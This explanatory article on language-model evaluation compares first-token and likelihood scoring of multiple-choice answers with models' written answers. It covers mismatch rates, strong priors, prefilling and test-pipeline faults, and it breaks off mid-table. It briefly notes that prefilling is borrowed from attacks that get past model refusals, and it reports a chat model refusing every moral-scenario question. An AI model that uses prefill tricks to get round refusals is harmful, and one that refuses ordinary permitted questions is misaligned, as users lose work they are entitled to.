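# Whether a language model's answer fits the prompt: correct choices, wrong reasons and unrelated text

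## What discrimination, generation and answer fidelity mean

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers and outside evaluators compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are multiple-choice because a machine can mark them quickly. The usual result is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key. Accuracy doesn't measure what the model would have written, so a model can get credit for the right option and then, when it writes out its answer, name a different option, give a bad reason for the right one, or produce text unrelated to the question.

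Discrimination is choosing among, ranking or judging answers supplied to the model. Generation is writing an answer piece by piece, without being confined to supplied options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, state the difference in terms of sets. Let $Q$ be a question and $A_Q$ the set of all its correct answers. In generation, the model receives only $Q$ and writes a response $R$, and the evaluator decides whether $R$ is in $A_Q$. In a multiple-choice test, the model receives $Q$ with one correct answer and several wrong ones, and only has to pick out the correct one.

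For example, a question might ask for the capital of Australia and offer the options A Sydney, B Canberra, C Melbourne and D Perth. For generation, $A_Q$ includes "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory" and many other phrasings. For discrimination, the model only has to rank B above the other three letters. Suppose a model does this and begins its response with "B".

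### Tokens and three kinds of model

Models read and write in tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single letters. Given the tokens $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$, the model outputs a probability $P(x_n \mid x_0, \dots, x_{n-1})$ for every token in its vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until the model emits an end-of-text token or the output reaches a set limit. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time and so gives one fixed output per prompt, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the Canberra case, the "B" becomes part of the input for the next step, but nothing in this procedure requires the later tokens to be about Canberra.

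How a model tends to respond to a prompt depends on how developers trained it. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) calls such cases "completion traps". In one of its examples, a prompt asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, and a base model added another question about how the student should proceed. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable replies, so it usually answers, though often after a polite opening. A reasoning model has been trained to write out intermediate steps before the answer, so its first token normally belongs to those steps.

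Evaluators adapt their tests to these differences. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical common sense in over a hundred languages, scores base models by the probability of each supplied solution and instruction-tuned models by the answer they write. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that base models typically need worked examples in the prompt before they return option letters. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) ranks options by probability for models with public weights and reads generated text for the rest, because outsiders cannot get their probabilities. Models in the same results table may therefore have done different tasks.

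### How evaluators score an answer

First-token scoring records the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. Suppose (the figures are invented) that after the Canberra prompt "B" has a probability of 0.55, "A" has 0.25, "C" and "D" have 0.05 each, and all other tokens, including "The" and "Sure", share the remaining 0.10. The scorer compares only the four letters and records B. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the recorded answers with what six instruction-tuned models went on to write. The two often differed, and for one small chat model they differed on about half the items of the exam benchmark MMLU.

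In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the four letters' combined probability, here 0.90, the option mass. It is worth checking because a scorer returns an answer however small the mass is. In their main experiment, each prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question and then asked for a forecast of whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of a hundred readers would answer it correctly. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token for the model Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, so the model was about to answer the quoted question. The permitted numbers had a median combined probability of around $10^{-15}$, yet a scorer confined to them would still have returned a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way ranked the readers' success no better than chance.

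Another method scores the whole text of each option. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the standard formula for an option $y$ of $m$ tokens after a prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The option with the highest sum wins. Every extra token lowers the sum, so long options are at a disadvantage. In another invented example, "Sydney" is one token with probability 0.30, and "Canberra" is two tokens with probabilities 0.28 and 0.97. The log-likelihoods are about −1.20 and −1.30, so Sydney wins. If each is divided by its number of tokens, Canberra wins, at −0.65 against −1.20, although the model is the same. Evaluators can also divide by length in characters or bytes, or subtract the option's log-probability without the question, which corrects for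 "Sydney" being a common word in any context.

Scores also depend on the layout of the prompt. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layouts. The cloze layout shows only the question and scores each full answer text as a continuation. The lettered layout lists the options and scores the letters. A hybrid lists the options but scores their full texts. Cloze scoring gave the more informative signal for small models, and the lettered layout became competitive as models grew. The gap between layouts can be large. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, scored 72.4% on the school-science test ARC-Easy with the cloze layout and 26.5%, close to guessing, with the lettered one. Biderman and colleagues read the outputs and attributed the gap to the model's failure to follow the lettered format.

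Even the direction of an effect can depend on the layout. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, measured the effect of compressing a model by storing its weights in 4 bits. On the same 2,000 items, in which the model must choose the correct answer over a made-up one, compression raised the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B by 9.8 points under one form of cloze scoring and lowered it by 13.6 under lettered scoring. They add that such items measure which of the given answers a model prefers, not how often it makes things up when it writes freely.

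An evaluator can also supply a single answer and ask whether it is true, for example whether the capital of Australia is Canberra. The score is then the probability of "True" or "Yes". This is still discrimination, but without rival options to compare. It has the same weakness as first-token scoring. Guo and colleagues examined the default true-or-false score in lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating a model's uncertainty. They found that on MMLU items "True" and "False" together often held almost none of the probability, because the Qwen3 models were about to write an option letter. The default score did no better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Comparing only "True" with "False" at the same position raised the result to 0.660, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A low total probability for the options therefore suggests that the model is about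 to write something else, but the score may still be useful.

Free text needs different marking. A rule can extract the answer, tidy its spelling and punctuation, and compare it with a reference. This works well for numbers and short names, but less well when models phrase things in their own way. Wang and colleagues found that string matching identified the chosen option in written answers to opinion-survey questions 55% of the time, compared with 99% for a classifier they had trained on hand-labelled responses.

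The alternative is a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Its accuracy can depend a good deal on whether it is given the right answer. Chandak and colleagues tested judges on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard mathematics problems, which software could check for correctness. They measured agreement with the correct grades on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when given the reference answer. The much larger DeepSeek v3 reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. Testing Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the problems instead gave an agreement of only 0.26, mostly because the model chose the right option on problems it got wrong when answering freely. Matching answers to a reference suits mathematics, but it would work less well for questions with many different correct answers.

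Researchers favor supplied answer options largely because scoring them takes less computation than generating answers. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring a candidate answer takes one pass through the model, while generation takes one pass per token.

### The four parts of answer fidelity

Answer fidelity is how well the written answer fits the prompt. The term is a working label, not a standard metric, and it covers four things that an evaluator can mark separately.

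Agreement means the written answer gives the same option the scoring method recorded. Relevance means the answer addresses the question, correctly or not, so "Sydney" is relevant to a question about capitals but a recipe is not. Support means the stated reasoning is sound and leads to the stated answer. Stopping means the output ends once the question has been answered.

Here are five ways in which the model might continue after its "B". First-token scoring marks all five as correct.

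| Full output | Accuracy of the written answer | Agreement | Relevance | Support | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B. Canberra, where the federal parliament sits." | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "B. The capital of Australia is Sydney." | Wrong | No | Yes | No reason given | Yes |
| "B. Canberra, because it is Australia's largest city." | Right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "B. Canberra. Question: What is the capital of Peru? A: Cusco B: Lima" | Right | Yes | Yes | No reason given | No |
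| "B. I'm sorry, but I can't help with that question." | No answer | No | No | No reason given | Yes |

Some of these marks are conventions. The quiz question about Peru counts against stopping but not relevance, because the model had already answered the prompt and a second penalty would count the same fault twice. The refusal passes stopping only in the sense that nothing follows it. It fails relevance because it does not address the question, though evaluators should label refusals separately from unrelated text.

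A marking rule that looks for the first option letter would return B for the Sydney answer and miss the problem. Under the grading instructions in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an answer is correct only if nothing else in it contradicts the main answer, and replies that decline to answer get a separate label. A judge model using these instructions agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of sampled responses to factual questions.

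Researchers have studied all four parts under other names. Wang and colleagues measure failures of agreement as a mismatch rate, which includes refusals. Biderman and colleagues mention relevance when they warn that ranking options does not directly test whether a model can generate "coherent and relevant text". Support is close to what Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call validity, which requires each step to be correct by the rules of its subject and the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026), a benchmark, has a separate track for stopping, which tests whether a model can select an end marker when the answer is complete. It also tests whether the model can pick a complete answer from eight candidates and whether it can produce the answer one character at a time.

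Fidelity is different from accuracy. If the model had written "A. Sydney.", the answer would have been wrong, but the text would still have matched the recorded letter, addressed the question and stopped. If it had written "A. Canberra.", first-token scoring would have marked it wrong, although anyone who read past the letter would have judged it right.

Explanation faithfulness asks whether a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the answer, which is a separate question from whether the explanation supports the answer. The fact that Canberra houses the federal parliament is a sound reason for "B", but the model may have produced "B" from a bare association between "Australia" and "Canberra" and added the parliament afterwards. Conversely, the false reason about the largest city could be a faithful account of the bad reasoning that led to the right letter. Nwadike and colleagues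 propose testing faithfulness by intervention, which means changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) collects studies showing that people find model explanations convincing even when they are wrong, so reading the explanation more closely is not an adequate test.

### The order of checks

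A strange answer can have several explanations, and some are much easier to test than others. The first step is to record the whole output, including any reasoning and where it stopped, and to read a small batch before running the full test. Biderman and colleagues recommend this because bugs in generation code are common.

Faults in the test itself can also lower a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity benchmark whose software cut off every output at the first line break. The reasoning model Qwen3.6 produced a line break before it reached any answer, so the software received empty text and scored the model 0.0%. Without the cut-off, it scored 85.9% on the same questions. Training can introduce a similar fault. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) reports that a model's score on BBH, a set of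 reasoning tasks, fell by almost half after further training. The score fell because the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, not because its reasoning had got worse. The training code had left the end-of-text token out of what the model learned to predict. Restoring that token, with the data unchanged, raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44.

The third check is whether the choice depends on the question. If the model would pick B even with the question about Australia deleted, its correct choice is no evidence that it knows the capital, so a wrong written answer doesn't conflict with any knowledge the choice showed. After this check, the evaluator can score the written answer for agreement, relevance and stopping, and then the reasoning for support. The evaluator can save time by running the third check alongside this scoring, but should interpret the results only when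 both are done.

The last step is to measure the generation-discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them on the same questions. Every earlier fault can create or hide such a gap. If someone had measured it for Qwen3.6 while the line-break rule was still in place, the model's written answers would have scored zero however well it could answer, and its entire judging score would have appeared as a gap.

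## Why a correct first token can precede a different or unrelated answer

Because first-token scoring ignores all probability outside the option letters, the recorded choice may have little to do with the answer a user would get. Take an invented example in which the right option is C and the model gives its next token these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Share among the four letters |
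|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | |
| "I" | 0.25 | |
| C | 0.06 | 54.5% |
| A | 0.03 | 27.3% |
| B | 0.01 | 9.1% |
| D | 0.01 | 9.1% |
| All others | 0.04 | |

The answer options have a total probability of only 0.11. C accounts for 0.06 of that, or 54.5%, so the scorer records C and counts the answer as correct. If the model wrote freely, it would begin with C in only 6% of samples. It would never begin with C under greedy decoding, because "Sure" is ten times as probable.

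### From the first token to the written answer

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, split the probability of a response into its first token $F$ and the rest of the text $z$, given the context $c$:

$$P(F, z \mid c) = P(F \mid c)\, P(z \mid c, F)$$

First-token scoring uses only the first factor, and only for four values of $F$. When the response opens with "Sure", the second factor decides which option the model ends up naming. The probability that the written answer is some option $a$ is therefore a sum over all possible openings:

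$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_F P(F \mid c)\, P(a \mid c, F)$$

In the invented example, suppose that after "Sure" the model names A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time. After "I" it refuses 80% of the time and names A otherwise, and after a letter it sticks to that letter. The written answer is then A with probability 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.50, C with probability 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.24, and a refusal with probability 0.20. The scorer marks the model correct, although its most common written answer is A, which is wrong. If the two percentages after "Sure" were swapped, C would be the most common written answer, but the first-token table would be the same.

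When a reply's first token is "A", the model may not be choosing option A, because "A" is also an English word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". It calls this "misinterpretation" and uses "misalignment" for cases where the most probable first token is not an option.

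The letter may also be an answer to a different question, as in the forecasting test by Guo and colleagues. Each of three Qwen3 models produced a permitted forecast after the letter on 61 to 63 of 64 items, so the requested answer came a few characters after the position that the scorer read.

### Why the text goes elsewhere

The most common cause is that models often open with a conversational phrase before answering. Kim and No measured how strongly models prefer particular first tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most probable first token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth had 0.000013. When they forced the model to start with the twentieth, it still solved 85.41% of the problems, compared with 87.69% when it started with the most probable. The probability of an opening is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer will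 be right.

Further training seems to sharpen the preference. In the same study, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B, a 2026 model, concentrated its probability on a single opening token, while the base version spread it more widely. Reinforcement learning can add to this, because the common methods credit every token in a successful response equally, including the generic opening word. The study's problems had no option letters, so the results don't measure how often letters and text disagree.

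Refusals can also cause a mismatch between the first token and the answer. A first token of "I" may begin "I think it's A" or "I can't help with that". Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the moral scenarios subject of MMLU, but first-token scoring still returned a letter for those questions.

Sometimes the mismatch arises because the prompt skews the first token more than the written answer. One prompt in the same study included a sample question to show the format, and the sample ended with "Answer: C". With this prompt, first-token scoring recorded C for Llama2-70b-Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options. When the sample ended with "A/B/C" instead, both the first-token letters and the written answers moved towards A and B.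 An evaluator who looked only at the first tokens could mistake copying from the sample for a preference for C.

#### Strong priors

A model may also drift towards text that was common in its training data, even when the prompt asks for something else. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, define this effect, called a strong prior, by splitting the prompt into a task description $T$ and data $D$. The data induce a strong prior if removing the task description hardly changes the output:

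$$\delta\big(P(\cdot \mid T, D),\, P(\cdot \mid D)\big) \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. In one of the paper's examples, from September 2024, GPT-4o was asked to write the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13. It left out 13 but wrote 26. By then the output contained a long run of consecutive numbers, and the usual next number was 26.

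Their explanation treats the model's distribution $p_M$ as a compromise between a distribution $p_C$ that takes the whole prompt into account and a distribution $p_L$ that follows the familiar local pattern:

$$p_M(t) \propto p_C(t)^{\gamma}\, p_L(t)^{1-\gamma}$$

In one of their tasks, the model must treat a sum as text, without calculating, and give the first digit of 23+63. The right answer is 2, but the familiar pattern is to work out 86 and answer 8. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that $p_C$ gives "2" a probability of 0.90 and "8" 0.10, that $p_L$ gives them 0.05 and 0.95, and that $\gamma$ is 0.4. The model answers "8" with probability 0.71, even though $p_C$, the part that follows the instruction, strongly favours "2".

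The proposed remedy runs the model twice, with and without the task description, and boosts the tokens that the task description made more likely:

$$p_\alpha(t) \propto p_M(t) \left(\frac{p_M(t)}{p_L(t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "2" rises to 0.76 in this example. In tests on eleven models and four tasks, the method increased the share of items completed correctly in 41 of the 44 model-task combinations, with a median gain of 40 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the instruction had affected the models' probabilities even where it had not changed what they wrote. The method needs a prompt that divides cleanly into a task and its data, and too large an $\alpha$ amplifies noise.

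A model's tendency to produce common text can cause an error late in an answer. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, gave Llama 3 8B a cipher in which each letter had moved one place along the alphabet. For "jogjefm" the model correctly wrote out i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then gave the decoded word as "infield" instead of "infidel". It had started the word with the token "in" rather than "inf", and "field" was a natural continuation. A grader who checked only the letter-by-letter working would have marked the item correct.

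When asked to count repeated letters, the same model favoured multiples of ten and got most other lengths wrong every time. Adding an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge considerably improved its results on some of these tasks. Further training of a few layers also improved them considerably. The training answers did not overlap with the test answers, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation for that improvement. The model could apparently do more than its first attempts suggested, at least on these small puzzles.

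#### Continuing the document

Base models may also continue the prompt instead of answering it. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) tested three base models on 1,000 instructions whose reference answers were in Nepali written with Latin letters. Before further training, between 54% and 92% of the outputs looked like English, depending on the model and the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B copied part of the prompt in 135 outputs under one prompt layout and repeated itself in 110 under another. Qwen2.5-3B returned nothing in 91 cases.

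The English outputs are weaker evidence of failure than the others, since the prompts didn't specify a language. Copying, looping and giving no answer are failures in any language. After training on 9,000 examples, these faults fell to about the rate that the same automatic checks found in the reference answers.

### How often letters and text disagree

The best-known measurement is the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, *My Answer is C*. They tested six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They took questions from MMLU, plus 414 questions on public issues from OpinionQA, which is built from Pew Research Center surveys. They asked each model every question ten times, with the options in different orders, and averaged the results.

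They also varied the instruction. The loosest version asked the model to select one option, the next asked it to give only a single letter, and the strictest asked it to start with a single letter. The fourth version included the sample question. These are the results on MMLU with the instruction to give only a letter.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
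| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

First-token scoring understated overall accuracy for all six models. Llama2-7b-Chat, for example, was right 41.0% of the time when scored by its written answers, but only 34.9% when scored by its first-token letters. On the moral scenarios questions, first-token scoring instead overstated the model's accuracy, because it refused to answer any of them in its text and so scored zero.

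The averages give only an upper limit on how many items had a correct letter followed by a wrong answer. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the items on which only the text was right must outnumber those on which only the letter was right by 6.1% of all items, and the two groups together can't exceed the 51.4% that mismatched. A correct letter therefore preceded a wrong or missing written answer on at most about 23% of items, and possibly on far fewer. Finding the actual number requires comparing the two results item by item.

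On OpinionQA, the mismatch reached 66.2% for Llama2-7b-Chat and fell to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals accounted for much of it, but not all. Stricter instructions generally reduced the mismatch but didn't eliminate it, even when the prompt told the model to begin with a letter.

#### The follow-up on robustness

A mismatch alone doesn't show which of the two answers deserves more trust. To compare them, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, made small changes to the question and checked which answer changed more. They introduced typing errors, swapped letters or words, and reordered the options, then calculated the entropy of the answers over repeated runs. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between two options.

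When the answer options were reordered, written answers were steadier than first-token answers in models where the two often disagreed. Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token answers had an entropy of 1.04, compared with 0.68 for its written answers. For Gemma-7b, which had the highest mismatch rate at 56.8%, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral 7B v0.2 had a mismatch rate of only 10.2%, and its entropy was 0.52 for both. With typing errors and swapped words, Mistral's written answers were very slightly less steady than its first-token answers, partly because in text it could also refuse or say that no option was correct.

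The gap in accuracy was also larger here. Gemma-7b scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by text. Part of the published mismatch comes from reading the wrong token, which a careful evaluator could fix. Gemma usually began with "Answer:" and the Llama 2 models always began with a space, so the answer letter came after the first token. When the researchers read Gemma's third token and Llama's second instead, the scored answers became a little steadier but were still less steady than the text answers, so part of the mismatch remained.

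Steadiness is not the same as correctness, of course. A model that refuses a question every time has an entropy of 0.

#### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the 51.4% and 66.2% figures describe older models, not current ones. Mismatch fell with size within the Llama 2 family, and the Mistral models had little of it. Newer models follow instructions better, so they might have even less.

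The mechanism still exists, though. Cappelletti and colleagues let models choose their first token from the whole vocabulary on MMLU questions. The most probable token was a valid option letter on only 9.5% of items for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7% for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, but on 85.9% for Qwen-2-7B. Results from Guo and colleagues on Qwen3 and from Kim and No on Gemma4 suggest that the mechanism persists in newer models. Neither of the last two studies compared option letters with written answers on ordinary multiple-choice questions, so neither gives an up-to-date mismatch rate.

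*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the probability that a model asked to choose a number would reply with only a valid number. For a range of 30, this probability ran from 0.211 to nearly 1 across the instruction-tuned set-ups in the main analysis, and fell as low as 0.002 among the excluded set-ups. How well a model follows an answer format evidently depends on the model and the prompt, and testing it is more reliable than judging by the model's release date.

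Access to the probabilities of commercial models varies. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, has no option probabilities for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini because they were not available. For GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface gave the 20 most probable tokens, which consistently included the option letters. This does not show that the model was likely to answer with a letter. In the example at the start of this section, all four letters could be in the top 20 with a combined probability of 11%.

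### The case for likelihood scoring

People still rank options by probability partly for historical reasons. *Look at the Text* points out that early base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, so ranking the options was the sensible way to get an answer from them. It remains a reasonable choice for base models today.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, which presents 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions, defends likelihood scoring on more general grounds. The method needs no parsing, so a model can't lose a mark for writing "The correct answer is (c)" under a rigid parsing rule that accepts only a bare letter. It gives the same score every time because it involves no random sampling. And because it compares all the options directly, it should be less sensitive to their order and wording, according to the paper.

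Parsing written answers does carry a risk, as the benchmark itself illustrates. Commercial models had to give a number inside a tag, and any badly formatted reply was marked wrong. The best open model scored 89.4% by likelihood, and the best commercial model scored 90.9% by written answer. Because the scoring methods differed, the 1.5-point gap is hard to attribute to the models. But parsing is a solvable problem, since trained classifiers can identify written choices almost perfectly, and a method that ignores the text also misses any refusal or contradiction in it.

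Repeatability is a weaker argument, because greedy decoding is normally repeatable too, and the benchmark used deterministic decoding for its commercial models. A score can also be repeatable for one wording but change when the wording does, as the first-token answers in *Look at the Text* often did. The same evidence counts against the claim about option order, but only when option letters are scored. CompMath-MCQ instead scores the whole text of each option and divides by its length, a method that neither of the two 2024 studies tested.

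The strongest evidence for likelihood scoring is the accuracy figures from Cappelletti and colleagues. Phi-4 would have begun its answer with a valid letter on only 10.7% of MMLU items, yet ranking the four letters gave an accuracy of 76.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The ranking therefore held information about the answer even when the model would have written something else first. But likelihood scoring can also underestimate a model's ability. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% on the same test, and 70.2% when the prompt included an instruction to answer only with one of the options.

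#### Ranking an answer and producing it

Even when whole answers are scored instead of letters, the answer a model ranks highest can differ from the one it writes. To score a supplied text, the software feeds it to the model one token at a time and records the probability of each next token, a procedure called teacher forcing. Each prediction is then based on the supplied text so far, even if the model was unlikely to have written it. In free generation, the model continues from the tokens it has already chosen, so one early deviation can lead to an entirely different answer.

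If a model gives the correct option's text a probability of one in a million and each wrong option's text one in a billion, it ranks the correct option first by a factor of a thousand but would write that text only about once in a million samples. Many of the other samples might give the same answer in other words, or might have nothing to do with it, and the ranking doesn't show which.

Pant and colleagues trained models to answer in Romanized Nepali, then measured both the likelihood each model assigned to the reference answers and the quality of the text it generated. They measured likelihood in bits per byte, which is the total negative log-probability of the reference answers (in bits) divided by their length in bytes, so lower is better. They measured generation with chrF++, which scores overlap with the reference from 0 to 100. Llama-3.2-3B was clearly ahead of Qwen2.5-3B on likelihood,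 at 0.779 against 0.821, but the difference in overlap was too small to separate them, at 30.51 for Llama and 30.61 for Qwen.

The sharpest contrast came from base models without further training, under one of the prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave the references a higher probability than the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did (2.027 against 2.225 bits per byte), but its outputs were less similar to them (9.89 against 12.51 on chrF++). It also returned 141 empty outputs out of 1,000, compared with 4 for the smaller model, so a developer choosing between them by likelihood would have picked the one that more often failed to answer.

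Each question had only one reference answer, so a good answer in different words would get a low overlap score. Pant and colleagues suggest that teacher forcing, the single references and the decoding settings may have contributed to the disagreement, but they did not test which mattered most.

### Prefilling the start of the answer

One fix, called prefilling, is to write the start of the model's response for it. In a chat model, the evaluator inserts a phrase such as "The correct option is:" just after the marker that begins the model's turn, then scores the next token. The model continues as though it had written the phrase itself, so the natural next token is an option letter rather than a word like "Sure".

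Prefilling keeps one opening from the sum over openings given earlier and drops the rest. This is why it can work so well for reading off a choice, and why the result may differ from what the model would have written without it.

Cappelletti and colleagues tested it on eight models and fourteen benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of MMLU items on which the most probable token was a valid letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. Accuracy from ranking the letters rose from 63.1% to 68.4% for that model and from 33.9% to 72.1% for Gemma-2-9B. The average gain across all the benchmarks ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The models' probabilities also matched their accuracy more closely on most of the measures used.

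Guo and colleagues got a similar effect in their forecasting test by starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". This raised the median option mass from below one half to above it on all nine models. The three Qwen3 models' average forecast score rose from 0.493, about chance, to 0.615. The prefilled phrase got the models to answer the right question, though they still did not answer it very well.

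The repair is incomplete for some models. Phi-4's share of valid letters on MMLU rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. On Social IQa, a test of social common sense, Mistral-Nemo-12B's share fell slightly, from 56.5% to 53.9%. Gemma-7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions fell by 13 points. In the number-choosing study, one set-up of Mistral-7B-Instruct gave valid numbers a combined probability below 0.0001 at every range, even with a prefilled opening. An evaluator therefore needs to check the option mass again after adding the phrase.

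Even when prefilling succeeds, it measures only which option the model chooses, not the full answer it would have written on its own. It can't show how often the model would have refused, because the evaluator has already written the start of a compliant reply. Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from attacks that use such openings to get around a model's refusals. With a reasoning model, starting the reply with an answer phrase also skips the reasoning that would normally come before the choice, so the score may understate how well the model performs in ordinary use.

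A prefilled score also doesn't measure what the model writes after the letter. Cappelletti and colleagues counted how many different tokens followed a valid letter. Their published ratios imply that prefilling reduced this number from about 42 to about 5 for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, which suggests that far fewer of the letters were the start of an ordinary sentence. They also compared prefilled scores with free-form answers on three benchmarks and found that prefilling was about as accurate, and sometimes more accurate. But two methods can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right, and a model that starts its answer with "C." can still go on to argue for A.

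## Recording the full output and ruling out faults in the test

Suppose a model ranks the right option first, but its written answer comes back empty or turns into another quiz. The model may have lost the question, but the software that runs the test can produce the same result. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit from September 2026, measured how much that software can matter. Four researchers in Qatar ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in all. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small open models that developers had trained for security work. The auditors write the score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ as a chain of steps:

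$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions, $P$ turns them into prompts, $I$ runs the model, $E$ extracts and marks the answers, and $A$ combines the marks into a score. A fault in any step changes $S$ even though $m$ is the same. The auditors found 15 kinds of fault, and a single one could move a model's score by more than 80 points.

### What to save

An evaluator should save the raw output before any program trims it or removes the reasoning, together with these settings:

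- the exact prompt, including the system prompt and any worked examples
- the chat template, which is the set of markers that show a chat model where each message begins and ends
- the stop sequences, which are strings at which the software cuts off the output
- the token limit, which is the maximum length of the output
- the decoding settings, such as greedy decoding or sampling at a given temperature (a number that controls how random the sampling is)
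- the model version and the date, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name

It also helps to record why each output ended, because the text alone often doesn't show whether the model emitted an end-of-text token, wrote a stop sequence or reached the length limit.

The prompt has to be exact because a few characters can change the output. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) examines prompts that end partway through what would normally be a single token. These prompts make the model's continuation significantly worse, and they are common in languages that don't reliably put spaces between words. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, base models often returned nothing when a coding prompt ended with the marks that close a block of code, probably because they treated the marks as the end of a document. Removing the marks made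 the test usable.

A benchmark's documentation is a poor substitute for these records. The auditors compared the documentation with the released code for nine settings on each of eight benchmarks. The two matched in only 28 of 72 cases. The documentation left the setting undefined in 36 cases and conflicted with the code in the other 8. Stop sequences were not documented for any of the eight benchmarks.

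One of those conflicts concerned CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge. Its paper specifies sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but its released script sets no decoding options, so in effect it uses greedy decoding. Primus-Merged, a security model with 8 billion parameters, scored 17.2% with greedy decoding and 57.2% with the sampling specified in the paper. On 274 of the 500 questions, the model's answer was marked right under one setting and wrong under the other.

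### Reading and labelling the outputs

The next step is to read a random sample of outputs in full. A sample of 80 is a reasonable start, though even if it contains no faults, the fault rate across all outputs could still be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

Random samples also contain few difficult cases. The auditors used GPT-5.4 as a judge to extract and mark answers, and human checkers agreed with all 80 of its decisions in a random sample. They then checked 120 harder cases, in which the judge had either found no answer or disagreed with a simple text-matching rule, and found that it was right on 113. A second sample, taken from the outputs that the extraction rule couldn't read, is therefore worth reading.

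Each faulty output needs a label that describes what went wrong. These six cover most cases.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request failed | The server returned an error and the model wrote nothing | SecEval allowed GPT-5.4 five tokens, but the server required a limit of at least 16 |
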